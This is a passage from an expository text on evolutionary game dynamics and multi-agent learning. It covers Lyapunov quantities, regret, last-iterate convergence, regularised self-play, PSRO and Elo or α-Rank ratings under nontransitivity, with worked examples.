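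Starting with 10% hawks, relative entropy falls from 0.51 to 0 and the mean payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.5. The hypercycle's equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, so relative entropy falls even though the population may be moving down from the peak of mean fitness. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture earns exactly the average payoff against every population, so relative entropy has no trend.

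Computing relative entropy, unlike computing mean fitness, requires already knowing the equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't cover some equilibria that attract all nearby populations but aren't evolutionarily stable. These require a different function in place of relative entropy.

### When evolution optimizes

Ecologists often predict a trait, such as clutch size or age at maturity, by finding the value that maximizes some measure of fitness. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out when such a measure exists. They write ρ(X, E) for the growth rate of a type with trait X in environment E, where E includes everything outside the individual that affects its success, such as food and competitors. The resident population shapes this environment. Evolution then maximizes some function of the trait if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

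ρ(X, E) has the same sign as ψ(X) + φ(E).

We can think of ψ(X) as the quality of the trait and −φ(E) as the difficulty of the environment. A type grows when its quality exceeds the difficulty and shrinks when its quality is lower. A resident population at equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks, so the difficulty equals its quality. A rare mutant can therefore invade only if its quality is higher than the resident's. If the mutant takes over and reaches equilibrium, the difficulty rises to equal the mutant's quality, which the next invader must exceed, so ψ rises with every replacement. Two-player games in which the payoff is a difference in skill have the same structure.

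Suppose types compete for one resource, and a type with parameters b and d grows at the rate bR − d when the amount of resource is R. The type grows exactly when R exceeds d/b, so the condition holds with ψ = −d/b and φ = R. Evolution minimizes the amount of resource a type needs to survive, which does not in general maximize growth. When R = 1, a type with b = 2 and d = 1 grows at a rate of 1, while one with b = 1 and d = 0.4 grows at 0.6. But the second type keeps growing until it has reduced the resource to 0.4, and the first type shrinks at that level.

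The condition requires that everything that matters about the environment can be put on one scale of difficulty. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet it, because paper does well in an environment full of rock and badly in one full of scissors. Metz and colleagues conclude that pure optimization works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) suggest in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that optimization nonetheless seems to work well in practice because researchers have tested its predictions only in similarly restricted cases.

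### Fitness flux

The physicists Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig proposed a measure in 2010 that does not need a landscape. Their fitness flux adds up the effect of selection on each change in the population as it happens. In the notation used here, it grows at the rate

Σ fᵢ dxᵢ/dt,

with each fitness taken at its current value. Under the replicator equation, this rate equals the variance in fitness, so the running total never falls. It adds up the first bracket of Fisher's split over time and leaves out the second. Mustonen and Lässig also allow for mutation, chance and changing selection. They proved that the flux is then positive on average under broad conditions, though it can be negative while a population is shrinking.

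In the prisoner's dilemma, the total flux is 1.5 as the population goes from nearly all cooperators to nearly all defectors. This total depends only on the start and end points, because the game has a potential function and the flux equals the increase in that function. In rock-paper-scissors, the total depends on the path. A population that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) returns to those shares after every lap, and each lap adds about 0.38 to the total flux, so ten laps add about 3.8.

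Fitness flux is therefore a sum along the path, unlike mean fitness or a quasi-potential, which are functions of the current state. The recurrence argument does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to regret. Fitness flux measures how much selection has taken place, but a high total doesn't mean the current population would do better than an earlier one.

### An experiment with yeast

Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a lineage in which successive gains in fitness did not add up. They had evolved about 600 yeast populations for 1,000 generations in a glucose-rich medium and frozen samples along the way, so they could revive ancestors and mix them with their descendants. To measure relative fitness, they counted the cells of each clone over 50 generations and calculated how fast the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts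 changed.

In one population, a clone from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and a clone from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than the one from generation 335. Yet the generation-1,000 clone often lost to the ancestor, though it would have been about 5% fitter if these gains had added up. It could win if it was common enough at the start.

The explanation involves a virus that lives inside the yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter cells. The virus produces a toxin that kills other yeast, and it makes its host immune to that toxin. The ancestor had both the toxin and the immunity. By generation 335 the lineage had lost the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it had lost the immunity too. The late clone was safe among its contemporaries, which no longer made the toxin, but not in a mixture with the ancestor. The starting proportions matter because a larger share of ancestral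 cells means more toxin.

Buskirk and colleagues tested this explanation by curing the ancestor of its virus. The late clone was 4.3% fitter than the cured ancestor at every starting proportion, so the lineage had kept the benefit of its mutations in the yeast's own genes. They also moved the virus from the generation-335 clone into the cured ancestor. The resulting strain's fitness did not differ significantly from that of the ancestor with its original virus, so the first gain of 3.8% came from the yeast's genes rather than the change in the virus.

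Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, say the toxin was lost because it is useless when every competitor is immune. The experiments support a more specific cause, which is competition between viruses inside the cell. Making the toxin did not detectably reduce the yeast's fitness, but mutant viruses had an advantage over the original virus within the cell. Buskirk and colleagues put both kinds of virus in the same cells and restarted each line from a single cell seven times, to limit competition between cells. Every line lost the ability to kill. Selection among viruses therefore damaged a defence that the yeast would need against its ancestor, while selection among yeast cells improved their growth.

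An experiment in the 1980s appeared to find the same pattern, also in yeast. Buskirk and colleagues argue that it was too short for the reported number of complete takeovers, so it probably compared coexisting lineages. Nontransitive contests between coexisting types are common in nature, but Buskirk's team knows of no other case along a single line of descent.

They also tested 142 populations founded by the same ancestor. By generation 1,000, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10% had lost both killing and immunity. The survey did not match the late clones against their ancestor, so these figures measure how common the viral changes were, not how common nontransitivity was. The ancestor's toxin harms only descendants with reduced immunity, so most of the populations that had lost just the toxin would probably not lose to the ancestor in this way.

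## Which quantities fall in zero-sum self-play?

Two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium forever, and their exploitability has no trend. Other learning rules for the same game drive exploitability, or some related quantity, to zero. The quantity that falls depends on the rule, so an engineer who changes the rule may also have to track a different quantity.

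### Best-response dynamics

In best-response dynamics, each player steadily shifts its strategy towards the best response to the opponent's current strategy. Let A be the payoff matrix, so that the first player receives pᵀAq and the second player pays it. If b is the first player's best response to q, and c is the second player's best response to p, then

dp/dt = b − p and dq/dt = c − q.

Exploitability is V = bᵀAq − pᵀAc. While b and c stay the same, it changes at the rate

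dV/dt = bᵀA(c − q) − (b − p)ᵀAc

= bᵀAc − bᵀAq − bᵀAc + pᵀAc

= −(bᵀAq − pᵀAc)

= −V.

The payoff when both players use their best responses, bᵀAc, cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player changes its best response only when the old and new ones earn the same, so V doesn't jump then. In every matrix game, exploitability therefore equals its starting value times e⁻ᵗ and halves every 0.69 units of time.

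Suppose both players start by always choosing rock, which gives an exploitability of 2. They shift towards paper until, at time 1.1, they play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Exploitability has fallen to 2/3, and scissors becomes the best response, so they turn towards scissors and later towards rock. They still circle the equilibrium, but each lap is smaller than the last.

The rule needs an exact best response at every moment. A program that can find one can also calculate exploitability with little extra computation, but no program can find exact best responses in chess or Go.

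### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds in every round with a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the exploitability of these averages goes to zero in two-player zero-sum games, though it doesn't have to fall in every round.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and keep their current move whenever it ties for best, the exploitability of their averages falls to 0.67 by round 3 and jumps to 1 in round 4. It jumps because both play paper once more when scissors has become just as good. It then falls to 0.44 by round 9 and jumps to 0.6, and falls to 0.33 by round 18 and jumps to 0.42. Each peak is lower than the last, so exploitability still trends downward. If the players switched moves at every tie instead, exploitability after n rounds would be exactly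 2/n, so it would never rise.

Outside zero-sum games, even the continuous rule can fail to converge to an equilibrium. In a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley, two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match. The second earns 1 if its number is one higher than the first player's, where 1 counts as one higher than 3. All other payoffs are 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with equal probability.

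Let W be the sum of what the two players would earn by best-responding to each other's current strategies. In a zero-sum game, W is exploitability. The calculation above gives, for any two-player game,

dW/dt = (the players' total payoff when their best responses meet) − W.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to 0. In Shapley's game, if both players start by choosing action 1, their best responses always form a combination in which one of them earns 1, so W approaches 1. W is 2/3 at the equilibrium, so the players never reach it and settle into a cycle instead.

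### Stable games

The falling quantity in best-response dynamics does survive in a class of games wider than the zero-sum ones. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, consider a population in which x lists the share of each strategy and F(x) lists their payoffs. They call the game stable if

(y − x) · (F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0

for all x and y. When members of the population switch strategies in a stable game, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt never improve, on balance, relative to those they abandon. This is the monotonicity condition that Cai and colleagues use, written for payoffs instead of losses.

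Zero-sum games meet the condition with equality. The hawk–dove game meets it strictly, and so does rock-paper-scissors if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. If a loss subtracts more, the game isn't stable. Under best-response dynamics, the gain available from a best response falls at least as fast in every stable game as in a zero-sum game.

For other learning rules, Hofbauer and Sandholm give other Lyapunov functions:

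| Learning rule | What members of the population do | Quantity that never rises in a stable game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Switch to the best strategy | Gain from a best response |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Switch to strategies that earn more than average, at rates proportional to the excess | Half the sum of the squared excesses |
| Smith | Switch to strategies that earn more than their own, at rates proportional to the difference | Half the sum of the squared differences, weighted by the share of the strategy they would leave |
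| Logit | Switch to a randomised approximation of the best response | Largest possible gain in payoff plus a multiple of entropy |
| Replicator | Multiply in proportion to payoff above average | Relative entropy from the equilibrium |
| Projection | Move the shares in the direction of the payoffs, as far as the limits on shares allow | Squared distance from the equilibrium |

Anyone who knows the current shares and payoffs can compute the quantities for the top four rules. The quantities for the bottom two require knowing the equilibrium and can stay constant in zero-sum games.

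A rule can move players towards better payoffs and still not converge. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule for ordinary rock-paper-scissors in which players switch only to strategies that earn more than average, but switch to rock very slowly when scissors is also doing well. The rule treats the other two strategies in the same way. From many starting points, the population ends up in a cycle.

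The best-response, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and logit rules avoid this because the rates at which players adopt each strategy are the gradient of a function of the payoffs. This function is a potential for the learning rule, and Hofbauer and Sandholm use it to build the Lyapunov functions for these rules even though the game itself has no potential function.

### Regret and averages

Many learning algorithms guarantee low regret relative to the best single choice in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, this is also a guarantee about exploitability. Suppose two players play T rounds, their average strategies are p̄ and q̄, and the first player's total payoff is U. The best fixed strategy would have earned the first player T max p′ᵀAq̄, and the best fixed strategy for the second player would have limited its losses to T min p̄ᵀAq′. Their regrets are therefore

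R₁ = T max p′ᵀAq̄ − U and R₂ = U − T min p̄ᵀAq′.

When we add the two, U cancels, and dividing by T gives

(R₁ + R₂)/T = exploitability(p̄, q̄).

If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the exploitability of the average strategies goes to zero. But the equation doesn't contain the players' current strategies. Theorists call a player's final strategy the last iterate and the average of their strategies over training the average iterate, and a guarantee for one doesn't always apply to the other.

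Replicator dynamics in rock-paper-scissors show how much the exploitability of the average and last iterates can differ. The logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. A player's regret for not having always played rock is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of rock's current share to its starting share, and the same holds for paper and scissors. If both players start from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), no share ever exceeds 0.5, so neither player's regret can exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. After 100 units of time, the average iterate's exploitability is below 0.014, while the last iterate's is still moving between 0.26 and 0.54, as it has from the start.

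During training, a neural network's parameters encode only its current strategy, the last iterate, because each update overwrites the earlier one. Getting the average strategy takes extra work, and *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mentions two ways to do it. One is to save checkpoints throughout training and pick one at random for play. The other is to store games from the whole run and train another network to imitate them.

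An alternative that needs fewer computing resources is to average the parameters. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that, in a real-time strategy game with hidden information, a moving average of the network's parameters, weighted toward recent values, consistently played better than the current parameters. The averaged agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The regret equation doesn't explain the improvement from averaging, because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks therefore generally produces a different strategy from choosing between the networks at random.

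Low regret guarantees less outside two-player zero-sum games. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis note in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over the players' joint choices in which no player would do better by always making one fixed choice. This equilibrium can be far from any Nash equilibrium.

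### Making the last iterate converge

The simplest way to make the current strategy itself converge is to look one step ahead, as the extragradient method does. In the game xy, where simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards, the trial step leads to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The real step from (x, y) uses the gradients at that trial position, which gives

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy,

y′ = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

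The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x′)² + (y′)² = [(1 − η²)² + η²](x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²),

which is smaller than before whenever η is below 1. With η = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the squared distance to 37% of its starting value, whereas 100 simultaneous steps multiply it by about 2.7. The improvement depends on the steps being finite. With η = 0.01, extragradient needs about 10,000 steps to make the same progress, and with infinitely small steps it would circle like the ordinary gradient rule.

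Exploitability does not fall at every step here. If both players must choose numbers between −1 and 1, exploitability equals |x| + |y|. An extragradient step with η = 0.1 from (0.5, 0) to (0.495, 0.05) raises it from 0.5 to 0.545. After eight steps it is about 0.68, even though every step has moved the players closer to the equilibrium.

The natural residual, a standard measure of how far a step would move the players after accounting for constraints, can rise too, so Cai and colleagues used the tangent residual, which never rises. In the game xy, away from the limits on x and y, the tangent residual is the distance from the equilibrium.

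Their convergence proof shows what a quantity that never rises is good for:

- At each step, the squared distance from the equilibrium falls by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the trial step.
- These falls can't add up to more than the starting squared distance, so at least one of the first T trial steps must be short, with a length of order 1/√T.
- A short trial step guarantees a small tangent residual at the next position.
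- The tangent residual never rises afterwards, so it must also be small at the end.

Without the final point, the proof would show only that the players were close to equilibrium at some unknown moment. Exploitability can't exceed √2 times the tangent residual times the diameter of the players' strategy sets. An engineer can plot this upper bound, which never rises, even though exploitability itself moves up and down below it.

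In the worst case, the last iterate converges more slowly than the average iterate. Its exploitability after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while the average's shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many steps for the last iterate, but only 10 times as many for the average. The 1/√T rate is for the hardest game for a given number of steps. Convergence in a single fixed game can be much faster. In xy, for example, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step.

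### A measure that depends on the future

Extragradient needs two gradients per step, and it does not guarantee low regret against an opponent who doesn't follow the same method. The optimistic gradient method avoids both drawbacks by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. If gₜ is a player's loss gradient at step t, the player moves from zₜ to

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηgₜ + ηgₜ₋₁.

Golowich and colleagues proved that the last iterate of this method also converges at the rate 1/√T in smooth monotone games without constraints. They could not use the length of the current gradient as earlier proofs for extragradient did, because each step depends on two past positions. The combined length of the current and previous gradients, a natural replacement, can rise even in a trivial problem. If a single player minimizes z²/2 with η = 0.1 and has just moved from 0 to 1, the next position is 0.8,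 and the combined length rises from 1 to about 1.28.

Golowich and colleagues instead used an "adaptive potential function". It corrects the gradient with matrices calculated backwards from the end of the run, so its value at step 100 depends on where the players will be at later steps. In a run of T steps, the function can still rise by a factor of at most 1 + O(1/T) per step, but these increases multiply to at most a constant. That is enough for a proof, but the function can't be used to monitor training because nobody can compute it until the run is over.

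The theorem's constants also limit its practical value. The step size η can be at most 1/(150ℓ), where ℓ bounds how quickly the gradients change. After T steps, the bound on the gradient's length is 60D/(η√T), where D bounds the starting distance from the equilibrium. The gradient's length is at most ℓD at the start, so even with the largest allowed step size, the theorem doesn't improve on that limit until T exceeds 81 million. Golowich and colleagues say they didn't try to optimize the constants and that better ones almost certainly exist.

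### Regularised self-play

Another approach changes the game so that the players stop circling. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Perolat and colleagues add a term to the payoffs that discourages players from straying far from a reference strategy. If μ is the first player's reference strategy, action i earns its usual payoff minus

λ ln(pᵢ/μᵢ),

where λ sets the strength of the regularisation. The term penalises actions that the player uses more often than the reference strategy does and rewards those it uses less often. The second player's payoffs get the same treatment.

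Let (p*, q*) be the equilibrium of the modified game, and let D be the relative entropy of the current strategies from it, added up over both players. Under replicator dynamics, the original payoffs contribute (p − p*)ᵀA(q − q*) to dD/dt through the first player and the same amount with a minus sign through the second. What remains is

dD/dt = −λ Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ*) ln(pᵢ/pᵢ*) − λ Σ (qⱼ − qⱼ*) ln(qⱼ/qⱼ*).

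In each product, the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so D falls, at least as fast as e^(−λt), until the players reach the modified equilibrium. When λ = 0, D stays constant and the players keep circling, as in the original game.

The players now converge, but to the equilibrium of a different game. Perolat and colleagues therefore make this equilibrium the new reference strategy and start again. If the reference stops moving, the extra term is zero at that point, so the players have found an equilibrium of the original game. A calculation like the one above shows that the relative entropy between a true equilibrium and the reference falls every time the reference moves.

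Exploitability need not fall along with it. Take rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled when paper meets rock, so that the equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With λ = 1 and a uniform reference at the start, the successive references are:

| Reference | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Relative entropy from the true equilibrium, per player | Exploitability |
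|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.059 | 0.67 |
| After one round | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.037 | 0.27 |
| After two rounds | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| After three rounds | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.017 | 0.24 |

The relative entropy measures progress better than exploitability, which on its own would make the players seem worse after the second round. However, the relative entropy again requires knowing the equilibrium.

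### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. DeepNash, which DeepMind researchers presented in 2022, applied regularised learning to the game with a neural network and reached the level of expert human players. Regularisation makes the last iterate converge, at least in theory, so DeepNash didn't need to store an average of past strategies.

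*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger successor, Ataraxos. Its regularisation draws the network's moves towards a fixed, simple reference, which picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Sokota and colleagues gradually weaken the regularisation while shrinking the updates, rather than moving the reference.

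The game xy shows why the two should shrink together. Suppose one player lowers xy + λx²/2 and the other lowers −xy + λy²/2. A simultaneous step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

(1 − ηλ)² + η²,

which is below 1 only if η is less than 2λ/(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.1, the largest safe step is about 0.2, and with λ = 0.01 it is about 0.02. Strong regularisation allows fast learning but leads to the wrong strategy in most games, while weak regularisation leads close to the right one but only with small steps. Sokota and colleagues start with the strong version and end with the weak one.

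They tracked the network's Elo rating in games against a fixed reference opponent. They call Elo "useful but flawed" in Stratego, partly because good players randomise, which can shrink the margins between players of different strength. They also tracked the entropies of the network's arrangements and moves, which measure how unpredictable these are. Both entropies fell smoothly throughout training.

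The entropy curves showed a failure that might not be visible in a rating alone. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the regularisation too quickly, the network improved rapidly at first, but its entropy collapsed. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. Weakening the regularisation too slowly left the network's play underdeveloped. Entropy is therefore useful as a warning signal but not as a score to minimise, since it can fall too quickly or too slowly.

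Neither curve measures exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly in a game this large. The closest thing to a test of it was a series of 20 games that Ataraxos played over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program would not adapt to him and paid him extra for wins and draws, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. One expert's failure to find a reliable weakness in 20 games is good evidence that the program is strong, but it can't rule one out.

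Averaging the parameters helped, as it did in Generals.io. Across three training runs, the network with averaged parameters was about as strong as the current network or stronger, and its strength varied less between runs. The main training run took a week on 16 processors. It used about a thirtieth as many games as the earlier Stratego project, at about a five-hundredth of the computing cost.

### Growing a population of strategies

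A program can collect many strategies and look for the best mixture of them, instead of updating a single strategy. The double oracle algorithm gives each player a small population of strategies and solves the restricted game in which both players must choose from their populations. Each player then adds a best response to the opponent's mixture in that solution, and the process repeats until no new best response exists. In a finite game, it ends at an equilibrium of the full game, at the latest when the populations contain every strategy. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extends the algorithm to large games by using reinforcement learning to train a neural network as each new best response.

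Exploitability can rise during training. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a three-strategy game. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and all other contests are draws.

- Both players start with only strategy 1. A best response wins 1 point from each, so exploitability is 2.
- Both add strategy 2. In the restricted game, strategy 2 is the only sensible choice, so both always play it. Strategy 3 would now win 2 points from each, and exploitability is 4.
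- Both add strategy 3 and always play it. Nothing beats it, so exploitability is 0.

In a larger game of the same type with nine strategies, exploitability rises in every iteration except the last. The restricted game leaves out strategies that would exploit its solution, so a player can become more exploitable by solving it perfectly. Engineers have to stop the algorithm early in large games, and the result can be more exploitable than the starting point.

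In anytime double oracle, each player instead chooses the mixture of its own population that does best against an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. In the example, after adding strategy 2, each player plays strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third. Strategies 2 and 3 each win 2/3 of a point on average against this mixture, so exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3 instead of rising to 4.

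Each player maximizes its worst-case payoff over all mixtures of its population, and the population only grows. The old mixture is still available, so the maximum cannot fall and exploitability cannot rise. Unlike most quantities in this section, this one never rises because the algorithm stores earlier strategies and can return to them. It can stay level, though, if the new strategies don't help.

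The guarantee weakens as the algorithm becomes more practical. Finding the exact best mixture requires solving a game against every possible opponent strategy. An intermediate version replaces the exact solution with a low-regret learner that plays repeatedly against exact best responses. If the error in solving each restricted game is at most ε, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε per iteration. The deep-learning version, anytime PSRO, trains a single opponent network by reinforcement learning while the mixture adapts to it. Because that network may not find the best response, the proof no longer applies, and McAleer and colleagues claim only that exploitability tends not to increase.

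Their experiments support this weaker claim. In Leduc poker, anytime PSRO with neural networks performed about as well as ordinary PSRO, but its exploitability fluctuated much less. In Goofspiel, a larger card game, it reached lower exploitability with a slightly smoother curve. The difference was clearest in a game with continuous actions, where PSRO's exploitability rose repeatedly and took about five million episodes to return to the level of a randomly initialised network, while anytime PSRO's rarely rose. In Goofspiel and the continuous game, McAleer and colleagues could only estimate exploitability by training new opponents against saved checkpoints, so some of the small fluctuations may come from those opponents.

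The population can also stop improving. Anytime double oracle can get stuck at high exploitability unless each best response it adds is new to the population. In a small game, the algorithm can check each response against a list of the strategies already in the population. With neural networks, reinforcement learning may keep producing slightly different versions of the same strategy, and the exploitability curve would then level off just as it does when training has succeeded.

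## Does beating earlier versions mean getting better?

Engineers who cannot compute exploitability usually test each new version of a program against older ones, and a rating system can turn a series of wins into a rising curve. These wins measure progress if strength is transitive, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor also beats every opponent its predecessor could beat. In nontransitive contests, each version can beat the one before it and the last version can still lose to one of its ancestors, as happened in the yeast experiment.

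### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess players. If two players have ratings a and b, the first player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Players with equal ratings should each win half their games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win 76% of their games, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. After a set of games, each player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets how quickly ratings move.

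The Elo formula assumes that one number per player is enough to predict every result, so odds multiply. A win rate of 76% is odds of about 3.2 to 1. If A has these odds against B, and B has them against C, then Elo gives A odds of about 10 to 1 against C, whatever their styles of play.

Suppose that training produces three versions of a program. Version 2 beats version 1 in 76% of games, version 3 beats version 2 in 76%, and version 1 beats version 3 in 76%. An engineer who tests each version only against its predecessor will give them Elo ratings of 0, 200 and 400. These ratings predict that version 3 beats version 1 in 91% of games, but it wins only 24%. If training continues this cycle, version 4 will play exactly like version 1 but have a rating of 600. The ratings will then predict that version 4 beats version 1 in 97% of games, when it should win only half.

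Testing every pair removes the false upward trend, but Elo's predictions are still wrong. Each version wins half of its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for matches that one side wins 76% of the time. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, gives an example with five players who all start at 1600 and play one another once. One player wins every game, one loses every game, and the other three beat one another in a cycle. With K = 15, the winner moves to 1630 and the loser to 1570, while the three in the cycle stay at 1600, so the ratings don't show the cycle. Richter adds that we can't tell from the results whether the winner played well or the others played badly.

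### Transitive and cyclic parts

Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, consider symmetric zero-sum games, where φ(v, w) is the payoff of player v against player w. Such a game is transitive if there is a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

It is cyclic if every player's payoffs average to zero over all possible opponents, so that wins against some balance losses to others. They prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) makes the same split for a table of results between a finite number of players. Candogan and colleagues similarly split a game into potential and harmonic parts.

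To split a win-rate table, we first convert each win rate into the rating gap that would predict it. A player's transitive rating is then the average of its gaps against everyone in the table, counting 0 against itself. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 by the equivalent of 200 points, version 3 beats version 2 by 200, and version 3 beats version 1 by only 100. The averages are −100, 0 and 100, which gives the following split:

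| Match | Win rate | Gap | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against version 1 | 76% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Version 3 against version 2 | 76% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Version 3 against version 1 | 64% | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The squared gaps add up to 90,000, with 60,000 from the transitive part and 30,000 from the cyclic part. A third of the variation is therefore cyclic, even though version 3 beats both of the others and the list of winners contains no cycle. In the earlier example with three win rates of 76%, all the averages are zero, so the whole table is cyclic.

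The split between transitive and cyclic parts explains when self-play can be trusted. In a transitive game, whatever improves a player against one opponent improves it against all others, so the choice of opponent doesn't change the direction of training. If win rates follow Elo's formula, the choice affects only the speed. A player has little left to gain from an opponent it almost always beats, and self-play avoids this by supplying opponents of equal strength. In a game with a large cyclic part, a change that helps against the current opponent may hurt against others.

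Balduzzi and colleagues respond by measuring a whole population of players. The score between two populations is the expected payoff when each plays the best mixture of its own members. Adding a member to a population can't lower its score against a fixed rival population, for the same reason that exploitability can't rise in anytime double oracle. They also propose a training method, rectified Nash response, that trains each member to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses. In Colonel Blotto, a highly nontransitive game about dividing limited resources, this method did better than standard PSRO, and both did much better than self-play.

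### Ratings depend on the pool

A player's rating can change when nobody's play has changed. If a second copy of version 3 joins the tournament between the three versions with win rates of 76%, version 1 beats both copies and now wins 59% of its games, while version 2 loses to both and wins 41%. The best-fitting ratings then put version 1 at 46 points above the two copies and version 2 at 46 points below them, so version 1 is rated 92 points higher than version 2 even though it still loses 76% of their games.

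In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings of fixed agents for Go and other board games varied significantly when the set of agents in the tournament changed. They don't report by how much, but they warn against comparing Elo ratings from different papers unless the tournaments were identical.

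For their own ratings, Ota and colleagues fix a baseline program at 1000 and use only each agent's results against that program. This removes the dependence on the pool, but the rating is then the win rate on a different scale. In 9×9 Go, their agent won 89% of its games against the baseline, which corresponds to a rating of about 1363. An agent that won every game would have an infinite rating, and these ratings don't show how two agents would do against each other.

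### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests why ratings often work anyway. The paper describes a game's strategies as a stack ordered by overall strength, where a layer is wider if its strategies beat one another in more cycles. It proposes that for games people actually play, the stack looks like a spinning top. In the wide middle, players of similar strength have many styles that form such cycles. The layers narrow near the top because good play leaves few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

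They prove that this shape exists for a broad class of games that unfold over many moves, and they look for it in nine real games. For each game, they make a table of results between sampled strategies and find its equilibrium mixture. They treat the strategies in that mixture as the top layer, remove them, and repeat the process with the rest. The layers were small at the top and larger further down. The sampling weakens this evidence, because the games have far more strategies than anyone can test and a sample may differ in shape from the full game.

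*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2022) found the same shape in data from over a billion games between human players, so the shape isn't just a product of how programs generate strategies. Players also had more trouble raising their ratings at the levels where cycling was most common.

If the claim is right, a rating curve is least reliable in the middle of training and becomes more reliable as play approaches perfection. The theory also implies that beating a training population guarantees improvement only if the population is large enough to cover the different styles at its skill level. But later attacks on strong Go programs showed that beating every human does not mean a program is close to perfect play.

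### α-Rank

Another way to deal with cycles is to give up on predicting individual matches and ask which strategies would survive in an evolving population. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, build a ranking from the following process:

- Everyone in a finite population plays the same strategy.
- A rare mutation introduces one player with a different strategy.
- Players copy one another, and are more likely to copy strategies with higher payoffs, until the mutant strategy has either taken over or disappeared.
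- Another mutation occurs, and the process repeats.

A strategy's score is the share of time the population plays it in the long run. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. When α is large, a mutant almost always takes over if it beats the current strategy and almost never does if it loses. In games with several roles, such as predator and prey, each role has its own population.

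In the cycle of three versions, the population moves from version 1 to version 2, then to version 3 and back to version 1, so each gets a score of 1/3. If we add a version 0 that loses to all three, the population soon leaves it and hardly ever returns, so its score is close to 0. α-Rank therefore distinguishes real improvement from movement around a cycle, which the chained Elo ratings did not. It treats the strategies in one of Conley's chain components as a group instead of ranking them by strength.

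Omidshafiei and colleagues apply α-Rank to AlphaGo, AlphaZero, poker and simulated football. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of strategies. But adding a copy of a version can still change the scores. With a second copy of version 3 in the pool, the population leaves version 2 twice as quickly, because either copy can replace it. The scores become 0.4 for version 1 and 0.2 each for version 2 and the two copies of version 3, so version 1 moves to the top without having changed. The score also doesn't measure how well off the players are. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gets almost the whole score, although both players would be better off cooperating.

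### Local, historical and global progress

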